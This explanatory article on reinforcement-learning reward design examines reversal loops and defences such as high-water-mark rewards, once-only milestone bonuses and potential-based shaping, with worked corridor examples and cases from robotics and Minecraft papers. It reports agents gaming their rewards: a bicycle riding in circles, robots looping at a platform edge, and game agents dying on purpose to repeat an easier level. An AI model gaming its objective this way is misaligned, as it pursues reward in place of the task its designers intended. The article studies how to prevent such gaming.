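# Paying for progress only once: high-water-mark and first-time milestone rewards in reinforcement learning

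## What is a reversal loop, and which progress rewards allow one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (such as a robot's position or the layout of a game board), chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts it so that the agent receives more reward. Many tasks end, for example, when the agent reaches a goal or runs out of time, and one run from start to end is called an episode.

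The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Designers usually weight that sum with a discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent 15 steps away and 0.84 to one 17 steps away. Discounting therefore slightly favours quicker routes, unless the factor is 1, in which case delay makes no difference.

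The simplest choice is a success-only reward (also called a sparse reward), which the agent receives only when it completes the whole task. But a new agent acts more or less at random and may never complete the task, in which case every episode has a reward of zero and the learning algorithm can't tell better attempts from worse ones. So designers often reward partial progress as well. They pick a progress measure, a number that depends only on the current state and shows how far the task has come, such as distance covered or height climbed, and they reward the agent when that number rises.

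In a reversal loop, an agent undoes progress and makes it again to collect the same reward repeatedly. For example, if the reward function rewards each metre gained but doesn't penalise each metre lost, the agent can keep collecting reward by walking back and forth over the same metre, possibly more than it would get by finishing. This can happen because the agent has no access to the reason for the reward. One defence is to reward the agent only when it beats its best progress so far in the episode. Another is to reward each milestone only the first time the agent reaches it. Whether a task needs either defence depends mostly on what the existing reward does when the agent steps backwards.

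### Four cells and seven moves

An agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, and must reach cell 3. The cell number measures its progress. The direct route takes three moves, but the agent could also go back and forth on the way, visiting cells 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3.

A signed delta is a reward equal to the change in the progress measure at each step, so a step back costs 1. A clipped delta pays the same for a gain but puts zero in place of the charge for a loss. The high-water-mark reward depends on the record, meaning the highest progress so far in the episode, and pays the amount by which a step raises it. A designer who prefers to name subgoals can attach a bonus of 1 to cells 2 and 3. The bonus can be repeatable, with a payment at every arrival, or it can be a once-only milestone bonus, with a payment only at the first arrival in the episode. The success-only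 reward pays 1 at cell 3. Without discounting, the payments come out like this:

| Reward | 0→1 | 1→2 | 2→1 | 1→2 | 2→1 | 1→2 | 2→3 | Total | Total on the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed delta | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Clipped delta | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| High-water-mark reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Repeatable bonus at cells 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
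| Once-only milestone bonus at cells 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Success-only reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dithering adds 2 to the clipped delta and 2 to the repeatable bonus, and nothing to any other row. The choice of two trips back is arbitrary, and a hundred trips between cells 1 and 2 would add 100 to either of those rewards. Reaching cell 3 is then a bad move for the agent, because it ends the episode and the agent can't collect any more reward.

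The signed delta does not allow a reversal loop. If pₜ is the progress measure after t steps, the total reward over T steps is (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_T − p_{T−1}). The intermediate values cancel, leaving p_T − p₀. A closed loop ends at the same progress value it started from, so its total reward is zero, however long the loop is and however many times the agent repeats it.

Clipping prevents this cancellation, because the gains and losses on a closed loop are equal in size and a reward that drops the losses keeps all of the gains. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, prove in general that the clipped deltas around a loop add up to half the total up-and-down movement of the measure, which is positive on every loop where the measure changes.

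A yes-or-no reward, which gives a fixed amount whenever a step improves the measure, has the same fault. In the corridor, where every gain is 1, it is the same as the clipped delta. It is worse when gains vary in size, because a centimetre forward earns as much as a metre forward. An agent can fall back a metre in one step, then recover in a hundred one-centimetre steps, earning the fixed reward for each.

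Reversal loops are therefore mainly a problem with clipped deltas, yes-or-no rewards and repeatable bonuses, not with progress rewards in general. Designers usually clip deltas because a signed delta penalizes the agent for detours that the task requires.

### The bicycle, and a recent repeat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, encountered this problem when training an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent then rode in circles around the starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage from their paper that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

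As in the corridor example, the bicycle moves toward a distant goal and then away from it, by about 40 metres each way on a lap with a 20-metre radius. If the reward counts only the approach, the agent earns reward on every lap. Murphy describes a similar problem with repeatable bonuses, in which a soccer-playing agent learns to repeatedly touch and break contact with the ball.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar provide a much more controlled version of the bicycle result. Their agent moves through a 9×9 grid towards a goal in the far corner. A wall blocks the way in one task and a line of lava in the other, each with a single opening. The agent sees only a small patch of the grid around itself and learns with PPO, a widely used algorithm for improving policies. In one condition, it received a clipped delta based on straight-line distance to the goal. They trained ten agents on each task for three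 million steps each, and none of the 20 learned to reach the goal. When the agents took their preferred action at every step, they looped in almost every test episode.

The same distance signal, in a form where losses count, gave very different results: all ten agents learned the wall task, and seven of ten learned the lava task. The comparison isolates the clipping about as well as one could ask, since the learning algorithm, the tasks and the distance stayed the same. (It is still one set of algorithm settings on two small grids, with agents that have no memory.)

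Their arithmetic shows why the loop was attractive. Shuttling between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, because the agent has to turn round at each end, and each cycle yields a reward of at most 0.118. The task reward can approach 1, but repeating the cycle forever at a discount factor of 0.99 gives a total of about 2.0, on the order of the discounted return for reaching the goal. An agent can also discover the shuttle within its first few moves, whereas the opening in the wall takes longer to find.

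### What discounting changes

The cancellation above is no longer exact when the discount factor is below 1, because later rewards then count for less. Suppose the factor is 0.9, which is unrealistically low for most tasks but makes the effect easy to see, and the agent steps from cell 0 to cell 1 and back under a signed delta. The gain of 1 counts in full, but the loss of 1 comes a step later and is discounted to 0.9, so the loop gives a net return of 0.1.

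So the plain signed delta does give a loop a small positive return. Repeating the loop forever gives 0.1 + 0.081 + 0.0656 + …, which converges to about 0.53. But an agent that steps up to cell 1 and stays there receives 1 and never loses any of it, so looping is the worse choice.

This holds beyond the corridor. Rearranging the discounted sum of signed-delta rewards shows that it equals a weighted average of the progress levels the agent later occupies, minus its starting level. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, summing to 1. Staying in cell 1 gives an average of 1. Alternating between cells 1 and 0 gives 0.53, which is slightly over half because the visits to cell 1 come first. A loop can therefore have a positive discounted return, but an agent that can stay at the top of the loop always does better by staying there.

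A small correction removes even that profit. Potential-based shaping starts from a potential, written Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state; a progress measure will do. On every move from a state s to a next state s′, the agent receives, on top of the task's own reward,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The only difference from a signed delta is the γ in front of the new potential. In the corridor, with the cell number as potential, the step from 0 to 1 pays 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The step back pays 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which counts as −0.9 because it comes a step later. The loop pays exactly 0.

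That exact zero depends on the starting point. A loop of L steps from a state s earns (γ^L − 1)Φ(s), as Khabibullaev and Dandekar derive, and this is zero only when the potential at s is zero. The agent loses 0.19 by going from cell 1 to cell 2 and back, and it loses the same amount by standing still in cell 1 for two steps, because the total depends only on the starting state and the number of steps. If the potential is negative, as when a designer uses minus the distance to the goal, the loop earns a small positive amount, and so does waiting. The important property is that a loop never earns more than doing nothing for the same length of time.

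Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape over the states, where the agent receives the discounted change in height and no round trip yields a net benefit. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019), which uses the undiscounted form, says that potential-based shaping was originally motivated by the fact that it leaves the total reward along a loop unchanged.

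### The 1999 theorem and its limits

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a potential-based reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, a stronger result than the absence of profitable loops. The core of the argument is the same cancellation, applied over a whole episode. The discounted shaping rewards sum to γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the designer sets the potential of every terminal state to zero, the first term vanishes whenever the episode ends in such a state. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), is fixed before the agent acts, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is optimal. A poorly chosen potential may still slow learning.

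The theorem also shows that, apart from rescaling the task reward by a positive factor, the potential-based form is the only one that is safe in every environment. Any other reward added to transitions between states will, in some environment, make a policy optimal that is suboptimal for the real task. Ng and colleagues say this holds "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. A clipped delta, for example, is harmless in a task where progress cannot go down, but the designer has no guarantee that it is safe in other tasks without checking. Ng and colleagues also traced some well-known "bugs" in earlier shaping procedures to rewards outside the potential-based form.

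The classical guarantee also requires a potential that stays fixed during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. High-water-mark rewards and once-only bonuses fall outside the guarantee because they depend on what happened earlier in the episode, which the current state may not show. *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a 2026 paper on rewards that language models write, notes that a one-time milestone bonus avoids repeated accumulation but can still change which trajectories the agent prefers, so closing the loop does not necessarily preserve the optimal policy.

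The theorem also does not guarantee that a learning agent will stop going round in circles. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested a proper potential built from the shortest path to the goal. It helped considerably on the lava task. But on the wall task, with a 5×5 view, three of ten agents got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten agents with the task reward alone succeeded.

One suspected cause of the failures was the small positive reward that a negative potential gives for every step spent waiting. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out did collect more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal (2.51 to 2.77, against 2.11 to 2.14). Shifting the potential upwards turned the waiting reward into a penalty, but two of ten agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown. Looping can evidently have causes other than a reward that favours it, so an observed loop is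 weak evidence of a faulty reward until somebody has added up the rewards around the loop.

### Clipped progress in current work

More than 25 years after the bicycle example, designers still write progress terms that reward gains without penalizing losses. Two recent robotics papers give their reward formulas in enough detail to check whether they include a record of past progress or a flag that limits a reward to the first time it is earned.

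In *Digital Twin–Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Mari, Nawaf and Drap (2025) train a small underwater vehicle to cross a rectangular area with about ten obstacles. Progress runs from 0 at the entrance to 1 at the exit, and the progress reward is positive when a step raises this measure and zero otherwise. As printed, the reward is proportional to the current level of progress, not to the gain, so a tiny advance near the exit earns more than a large one near the entrance. This makes it closer to a yes-or-no reward than to a true clipped delta. The agent also receives a bonus when it crosses 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. The formulas contain neither a record of the highest progress so far nor a once-only flag, so on paper a vehicle that drifts back over the halfway line and crosses it again receives the bonus again.

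This vehicle moves at constant speed and can turn up to 45 degrees per step, so it can complete a circle in eight steps. Part of each circle would earn progress reward, and a circle across a milestone line would earn that milestone's bonus on every lap. Mari and colleagues report no such behaviour, and their test results leave little room for it, since all 100 episodes ended at the exit (55), in a collision (17) or outside the permitted area (28). They give the bonuses as symbols without values, so readers cannot calculate whether circling would have earned more than exiting. The bonus for reaching the exit, a discount factor of 0.95 and the risk of collision may have been enough to discourage circling. The code could also contain a flag that prevents repeat bonuses, even though the equations don't show one.

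The clipped delta in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) is a clear example of a reward that allows a reversal loop. A simulated Franka Panda robot arm must bring its gripper to a target point, past two pillars that it cannot observe. One term of the reward is max(0, d_{t−1} − d_t), where d is the distance to the target, with a weight of 1. Hao explains the clipping by the need for detours around the pillars. The formula again has no record and no flag. The printed pseudocode confirms this, since its only inputs from the past are the previous position and the size of the previous action, and neither can show how close the gripper came earlier in the episode. The arm can receive the success bonus of 5 only once, but only because reaching the target ends the episode.

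Here the other reward terms remove the incentive to loop. At every step, the reward subtracts the current distance to the target plus a fixed 0.05. If the gripper backs off by a distance x and returns, the distance penalty rises by x for one step, and the clipped term then adds x for the return. Without discounting, the total is the same as for waiting at the nearer point. With Hao's discount factor of 0.99, it is slightly lower. The distance penalty therefore replaces the penalty for moving away that clipping removed. This balance depends on the weights. If the clipped term had a weight of 2, backing off and returning would beat waiting, although the step penalty and the success bonus would still favour finishing.

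The clipped term made little difference in this task. Policies that Hao trained without it reached the target without a collision in 93.7% of episodes, compared with 94.3% for policies trained with it.

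## What exactly do high-water-mark and once-only rewards pay?

High-water-mark rewards and once-only milestone bonuses add the memory that the reward formulas for the underwater vehicle and the robot arm lack. This memory can be as small as a single number storing the best progress so far, or one on-off flag for each milestone.

For a high-water-mark reward, the training program does the following:

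1. At the start of the episode, store the starting progress p₀ as the record m.
2. After each step, read the new progress p and pay max(0, p − m).
3. Then, if p is higher than m, replace m with p.
4. Keep m until the episode ends.

The program has to compute the reward before it updates the record. If it updates the record first, it will always compare p with a record at least as high as p, and the agent will never receive a reward. When the progress measure is a distance to a goal, smaller is better, so the program stores the shortest distance so far and gives a reward equal to the amount by which a step shortens it.

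### Why the total has a ceiling

Write mₜ for the record after t steps. If step t sets no record, the payment is zero and the record stays where it was. If the step does set one, the payment is pₜ − mₜ₋₁, and since pₜ is now the record, this equals mₜ − mₜ₋₁. So in both cases the payment is the change in the record, and over T steps the payments add up to

(m₁ − m₀) + (m₂ − m₁) + … + (m_T − m_{T−1}) = m_T − p₀.

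The rewards add up to the final record minus the starting value, by the same cancellation that makes the signed delta safe, but here the record never falls. If the progress measure cannot exceed some p_max, no episode's total reward can exceed p_max − p₀, which is 3 in the four-cell corridor. The first lap of a loop gives reward only when it raises the record. After that lap, the record is at least as high as every point on the loop, so every step of later laps gives zero reward.

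Discounting doesn't raise the maximum total reward, because the rewards are never negative and the discount factor can only shrink them. It does make early records worth more than late ones. A loop can yield a small discounted gain under a signed delta, but under these rewards it yields nothing after the first lap.

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same reward by starting with a quantity that a designer wants to maximise over a whole episode, such as the highest value reached. The reward at each step is the change in that quantity so far. For the maximum, this is max(0, new value − record). Their version also adds the starting value to the first step's reward, so the rewards sum to the maximum itself. They prove that the expected total reward equals the expected maximum under any policy,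 even when the environment is random.

So a high-water-mark reward trains an agent to maximize its peak progress, while an undiscounted signed delta trains it to maximize its final progress. The total rewards differ by m_T − p_T, the progress the agent has lost since its peak.

In some tasks, only the best result reached during an episode counts. *Exploratory Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that divides the nodes of a network into two groups, aiming for as many connections between the groups as possible. The answer is the best division found at any point in the episode, so the agent can pass through bad divisions on the way to better ones. The reward for each step is the improvement over the best division so far, divided by the number of nodes, and there is no penalty for a step that makes the division worse.

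The same method also works for penalties. Nägele and colleagues train a simulated lunar lander that loses reward whenever it exceeds its top speed so far, and the penalties add up to a constant times its top speed for the whole flight. Agents trained this way found a better trade-off between landing well and keeping top speed low than agents penalized for squared speed at every step.

The proof depends on measuring each gain from the record, and it fails if gains are measured from the previous step instead. *PoliFormer* (2024), a paper on robot navigation, defines the distance reward as the change in distance between two consecutive steps, which the robot receives only if it is now closer to the target than at any earlier point in the episode. Suppose the record is 5 metres and the robot retreats to 5.25 metres, then advances to 4.99. It has improved the record by 1 centimetre but moved 26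 centimetres closer since the previous step, so by the printed definition it receives 0.26. A hundred such manoeuvres would improve the record by 1 metre and give a total reward of 26. Whether a robot could do this depends on how finely it controls its movements, and the code may actually measure from the record.

### Milestones in order, and milestones in any order

A once-only milestone bonus needs a flag for each milestone:

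1. At the start of the episode, switch every flag off.
2. After each step, check the milestones whose flags are off. If the agent has reached one, pay its bonus and switch its flag on.
3. Leave that flag on until the episode ends.

The agent can receive each bonus only once, so its total is the sum of the bonuses for the milestones it reaches. The budget is the sum of all the bonuses.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the rule with a two-state example. The agent receives a reward only the first time it reaches the second state. It can then stay or go back, but neither choice earns any more reward. A reward for every arrival would favour leaving and returning, and a reward for every step in the second state would favour staying there forever.

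Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them, is now a common setting for such rewards. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the agent receives 1 for each of twelve items on the way to a diamond, once per episode, so the maximum is 12 per episode. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) uses Crafter, a similar but simpler game with 22 achievements worth 1 each. Crafter also adds 0.1 when the agent gains health and subtracts 0.1 when it loses health, so 22 is the maximum from achievements alone.

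A flag is too strict when the task needs several of the same thing. An iron pickaxe takes three iron ingots, and a once-only bonus gives no credit for the second and third. The program can then store a counter in place of the flag and pay for the first few occurrences. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) gives a complete budget of this kind for making an iron pickaxe from nothing:

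| Event | Payment each time | Paid at most | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine a log | 1 | 4 times | 4 |
| Craft planks | 2 | 3 times | 6 |
| Craft a crafting table | 3 | once | 3 |
| Open the crafting table | 3 | once | 3 |
| Craft a stick | 4 | once | 4 |
| Craft a wooden pickaxe | 8 | once | 8 |
| Mine cobblestone | 4 | 3 times | 12 |
| Craft a stone pickaxe | 20 | once | 20 |
| Craft a furnace | 8 | once | 8 |
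| Mine iron ore | 4 | 3 times | 12 |
| Smelt an iron ingot | 10 | 3 times | 30 |
| Craft the iron pickaxe | 30 | once | 30 |
| Total | | | 140 |

The caps matter most for the easy events. Without them, an agent could open and close the crafting table 47 times and collect more reward than the entire task provides.

Some milestones lie along a single scale, like the quarter, half and three-quarter lines in the underwater vehicle's course. Let B(p) be the sum of the bonuses for milestones at or below progress level p. An agent whose record is m has switched on exactly the flags at or below m, so it has earned B(m) in bonuses, minus any for milestones it had already passed at the start. The once-only bonus is therefore a high-water-mark reward with B as its progress measure. B is coarser than the original measure because it is flat between milestones, so the agent earns nothing until it reaches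 the next one.

The benchmark *EviCraft* (2026) uses this equivalence for scoring. It lists 22 Minecraft milestones worth 10 to 300 points, in four phases that each need items from the one before. A run's score is the highest value it has reached. The score is used for testing, not training, but rewarding an agent by the size of each rise in the score would create a high-water-mark reward totaling at most 300 per run.

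The equivalence fails when the milestones have no fixed order. Suppose an agent must find a key and a torch, in either order. It picks up the key, loses it, and then picks up the torch. The once-only bonuses total 2, but a high-water-mark reward on the number of items in hand gives only 1, because the agent never holds both at once. No measure of the current state alone could reproduce the once-only bonuses here, since an agent holding only the torch may or may not have had the key before.

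Unordered milestones can also make a detour more rewarding, even though rewarding each one only once limits the total. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent moves through a city from one street panorama to the next. Between 200 and 100 metres from the goal, it can collect early rewards, which rise from zero to the full goal reward as the distance shrinks. To prevent the agent from harvesting rewards around the goal, each panorama gives a reward only once, and only when the agent is getting closer. But the paper notes that an agent could still earn slightly more by taking a longer path. Each panorama is in effect a milestone, and a roundabout route passes more of them.

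The number of milestones can be very large, and the designer needn't name them in advance. The network-dividing agent also receives a small bonus the first time in an episode that it reaches a given division that no single move would improve. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes NovelD, which goes further by rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, but only on the first visit in an episode, so that it doesn't move back and forth between new and old ones. With so many states available, the length of the episode may limit how many rewards the agent can collect more than the number of milestones does.

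### A robot hand that reaches, lifts and carries

Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023), in *DexPBT*, combine records and a milestone in one reward. They train a simulated robot arm with a four-fingered hand to pick up an object from a table and bring it to a target position, in some tasks with a particular orientation. The reward at each step is

r = r_reach + r_pick + r_targ − r_vel,

where the last term is a penalty for fast joint movements. The reaching term is a high-water-mark reward:

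r_reach = α_reach × max(d_closest − d, 0).

Here d is the distance in metres from the hand to the object, d_closest is the smallest such distance so far in the current attempt, and α_reach is a weight, initially 50. If the hand starts 0.4 metres from the object, this term can add at most 50 × 0.4 = 20 to the total reward, however the hand moves. Once the hand reaches the object, the term adds nothing more.

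The lifting term is

r_pick = (1 − picked) × α_pick × h + r_picked,

where h is the object's height above the table. The flag "picked" changes from 0 to 1 when the object rises above 15 centimetres, and at that moment the agent receives r_picked, a single bonus of 300. From then on, the term for carrying the object takes over:

r_targ = picked × α_targ × max(d̂_closest − d̂, 0) + r_success.

This has the same form as the reaching term, with d̂ as the distance from the object to its target. When orientation matters, d̂ is the largest distance between matching points on the object and the target, so turning the object the right way also counts as progress. The term's weight is 200, so carrying an object 50 centimetres gives a reward of at most 100. The agent receives the success bonus of 1,000 when the object is within tolerance of the target.

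The flag keeps the agent from working on the last stage too early. Petrenko and colleagues point out that if the agent could earn the lifting and carrying rewards at the same time, it might slide the object to the table edge nearest the target and stop there, because trying to lift it would risk dropping it.

*DexPBT* also argues that the reaching and carrying terms remove the incentive to hover. Many robot rewards are given at every step for being near the goal, so an agent can do well by stopping just short, because finishing would end the rewards. In *DexPBT*, the maximum total reward from both terms depends only on the starting distances, so the agent can't keep collecting reward near the goal. This argument is right, but the cap is only part of the reason. If an ordinary proximity reward were capped, the agent could still hover until it had collected the full amount. Here, hovering earns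 nothing, because the terms reward the agent only for getting closer than it has been before. It can earn the reward for the remaining distance and the bonus of 1,000 only by continuing toward the goal.

The argument does not apply to the lifting term, and Petrenko and colleagues do not use it there. That term rewards height at every step, without tracking a record height. An agent that held the object just under the 15-centimetre line would earn almost 20 × 0.15 = 3 per step. With their initial discount factor of 0.99, hovering there forever would earn just under 300, about the same as the pick-up bonus alone, and the agent would miss the carrying reward and the success bonus. A time limit on each attempt reduces the total further. Hovering is therefore a bad choice with these weights, but a designer who made the lifting weight several times larger would need to redo the calculation.

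### When to clear the record

The budget covers only the period between one clearing of the record and the next. If the program clears the record during an episode and restarts it from the agent's current progress, each clearing begins a new period, and the total reward is the sum of each period's peak progress minus its starting progress. If the program never clears the record, this is the ordinary high-water-mark total. If it clears the record after every step, the agent receives max(0, pₜ − pₜ₋₁) at each step, which is the clipped delta. Frequent clearing therefore lets the agent earn reward repeatedly by losing and regaining the same progress, which the record was meant to prevent.

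When an episode contains several tasks, some records have to be reset between them. In *DexPBT*, each success starts a new attempt with a new target, up to a maximum number of consecutive successes, and the distance records are reset for each attempt. A drop or a timeout ends the whole episode, so the agent can reset the records within an episode only by completing the task, which also earns the success bonus. Repeating this is a loop in a sense, but it is the behaviour the designers want.

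Liang, Ardalan and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, deal with a less tidy case. Their four-legged robot walks to a series of goals, and a new goal may appear either after the robot has reached the old one or while it is still on the way. The progress reward is

R = λ × max(d_min − d, 0),

where d is the distance to the current goal, d_min is the smallest distance to that goal up to the previous step, and λ is a weight. (A separate term of the same form rewards vertical progress.) The training program starts a new running minimum for each goal. Without this, a robot that had come within half a metre of one goal would earn nothing on its way to the next until it was within half a metre of that one too, which would leave it without guidance for almost the entire walk. With it, the budget for the episode is λ times the sum of the distances to each goal at the moment it appeared.

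This is safe because the training program chooses the goals. If the robot could request a new goal halfway along a corridor, then walk back and have another placed ahead of it, it would get a new reward budget with each goal.

If an agent can clear the record itself, it can earn the same rewards repeatedly. Suppose a lever in cell 2 of the corridor returns the agent to cell 0 and clears the record. The agent earns 1 for each of its two moves to cell 2, pulls the lever on its third move, and starts again. A hundred rounds give a total reward of 200, while walking to cell 3 and finishing gives 3. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating the cycle forever is worth 67 and finishing is worth 2.97. In general, if the agent gains G between the start and its peak, and needs L steps for the climb and the reset together, it earns G every L steps for as long as the episode lasts.

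So the reversal loop returns on a larger scale, running from the start to the peak and back instead of between two neighbouring cells. A new agent is less likely to stumble on it, but it can yield more reward per move. The loop between cells 1 and 2 under a clipped delta earns 1 every two moves, while the loop with the lever earns 2 every three, because the lever saves the agent the walk back.

The video game Road Runner provides a real case with the same structure, although the reward is the game's own score and not a high-water mark. The player collects birdseed while a coyote gives chase. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes agents that learn to get themselves killed at a precise moment on the first level. They then repeat part of that level, where they score more than they would on the harder second level. A once-only bonus for each piece of birdseed would not prevent this if the program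 reset the flags at every death.

The remedy is to keep the record through any setback the agent can cause, and to clear it only when the agent completes a task or when something outside its control changes the goal. *EviCraft* keeps the record through death in its scoring. Agents come back to life with their earlier score, so achieving something a second time adds nothing to it. Clearing the record at the end of an episode is normally harmless, because the return the agent maximises also stops there.

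### Charging for every step without a record

Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, keep the record but drop the amounts. They train a human-shaped robot to climb onto platforms up to 0.8 metres high, with a reward of the form

rₜ = 0 if xₜ > x*ₜ, and −1 otherwise,

where xₜ is the current progress and x*ₜ is the best progress before this step. In other words, the robot pays a charge of 1 for every step that sets no new record. For climbing, they apply the rule separately to the height of the lower body and the forward position of the centre of mass, with a weight of 4 each, and both charges stop once the robot has reached the goal.

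This variant also keeps the robot from gaining reward by retreating and repeating its progress. A robot that does so is penalized at every step until it passes its old best, so it does no better than by standing still. Wang and colleagues chose a yes-or-no rule because it gives no extra reward for a large gain. In their view, this removes the pressure to rush, so the robot can take its time to find a secure hold, and penalties for hard impacts don't have to compete with a reward for speed. However, a robot that holds still while it places a leg gets the same penalty per step as one that slides backwards, unless one of its two progress measures is still rising.

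If the robot spends N steps short of the goal and K of them set a record on a given measure, its total penalty on that measure is N − K, before weighting. Unlike a high-water-mark total, this total doesn't depend on the size of the records. It can range from zero to N, and the distance to the goal doesn't limit how many steps can avoid the penalty.

Suppose an episode lasts 350 steps, one of the lengths that Wang and colleagues list, and a single measure must rise by 0.8 metres. One robot climbs in 50 steps, including 20 in which it pauses to find a foothold, and then rests at the goal. Its total penalty is 20. A second robot rises by 2 millimetres at every step, so it gains only 0.7 metres by the end of the episode and misses the goal, but receives no penalty. The rule therefore favours the robot that failed, whereas a high-water-mark reward would have given 0.8 to the first robot and 0.7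 to the second. A longer episode would not solve the problem, because a robot that covers half of the remaining distance at every step sets a record each time and never reaches the goal.

Such perfectly steady creeping may be hard to sustain on a real body, and the robots that Wang and colleagues trained did learn to climb. Their full reward also includes a bonus for a good final posture, which the robot can earn only during the last second of the episode, if it has reached the goal. This bonus encourages the robot to reach the goal but not to get there early.

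A designer could also require a minimum improvement for the robot to avoid the penalty on a step. With a minimum of 1 centimetre, the robot can set at most 80 records in a climb of 0.8 metres, so if it still hadn't arrived after 350 steps, it would have received the penalty on at least 270 of them.

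## Do these rewards stop reversal loops in experiments?

Wang and colleagues tested their penalty for each step without a new record against six other rewards. Two of the six led to reversal loops, while the robot trained with the penalty learned to climb. However, the rewards differed in more than their use of a record, so the record may not fully explain the result.

### A humanoid at the edge of a platform

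In the climb-up task, a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints, must get on top of a platform 0.55 to 0.85 metres high. It starts 15 to 35 centimetres from the platform's side and may face up to 60 degrees away from it. The robot succeeds when its lower body is higher than the platform's edge and its centre of mass is past the edge. A separate penalty for hard impacts starts at a contact force of 500 newtons and grows exponentially. For a single step, the penalty is about 3 at 638 newtons and about 147 at 1,000 newtons.

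For each alternative, Wang and colleagues replaced the record-based charge with another task reward. They kept the other weights and the training settings the same, except in one case where they cut the force penalties.

| Reward | What the robot receives at each step | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Record-based charge | −4 for each of two progress measures that sets no record, until it reaches the goal | To climb |
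| Velocity | Up to 8 for matching a commanded speed and turning rate | To approach the edge, where it got stuck |
| Curiosity | A bonus for unfamiliar states, plus 8 when the success condition holds | To explore, but not to climb |
| Distance | Up to 8, rising as it gets closer to a target on the platform | No policy that was both successful and safe |
| Distance, with force penalties cut to a tenth | The same | To jump onto the platform, with hard impacts |
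| Direction | Between −8 and 8, depending on how directly it is moving towards the target | To loop at the edge |
| Increment | 4 for each of two progress measures that has risen since the previous step, until it reaches the goal | To loop at the edge |

They then ran each trained policy through 1,000 simulated trials, and the record-based policy succeeded in 98.8%. On the real robot, it succeeded in 44 of 45 attempts on platforms of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 metres. Wang and colleagues chart the other policies' scores and describe their failures. They kept the distance-trained policy off the real robot because its impacts were too dangerous.

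Although the record-based policy was gentler by comparison, its maximum contact force still averaged 638 newtons, which is above the level where the penalty begins. The standard deviation was 479 newtons, so some climbs must have been much rougher. The 1,000 trials measure how reliably a finished policy climbs. Measuring how reliably training produces such a policy would require repeated training runs.

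Under both the Direction and the Increment reward, the robot moved in loops, retreating abruptly from the edge and then advancing slowly. The formulas lead one to expect this, because both rewards count steps and ignore distance. If the robot retreats in one quick step and regains the ground in nine slow ones, it receives 36 per loop from Increment on a single progress measure.

The direction reward penalizes the retreat, but the robot still gains from the loop. A step straight towards the target earns 8 at any speed, and a step straight away from it loses 8, so the same loop earns 72 − 8 = 64. To prevent a reversal loop, the penalty for moving backwards has to match the distance lost, as it does under a signed delta.

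The formula in Wang and colleagues' appendix defines Increment as a fixed reward for any improvement, however small. Their main text instead describes it as rewarding the difference between the previous and current distance from the goal. That would be a signed delta, under which the agent could not have gained reward by repeating this loop. The experiment therefore shows a yes-or-no reward failing at the platform's edge and is not evidence against signed deltas.

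### What did the record contribute?

Increment and the record-based charge are both yes-or-no rewards on the same two progress measures, but Increment compares the robot's progress with the previous step, while the charge compares it with the record. Increment is also a bonus, whereas the charge is a penalty. Both stop at the goal, so by finishing, the robot gives up future bonuses under Increment but avoids future penalties under the charge.

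The earlier robot example, with a single progress measure and a weight of 1, shows how much each difference could matter. That robot takes 50 steps of a 350-step episode to climb, pausing for 20 of them. A second robot reaches the edge in 10 steps and spends the remaining 340 repeating one quick step back and nine slow steps forward, without ever passing its record.

| Reward at each step short of the goal | Climbing robot | Looping robot |
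|---|---|---|
| +1 for a rise since the previous step (Increment) | 30 | 316 |
| −1 without a rise since the previous step | −20 | −34 |
| +1 for a new record | 30 | 10 |
| −1 without a new record (record-based charge) | −20 | −340 |

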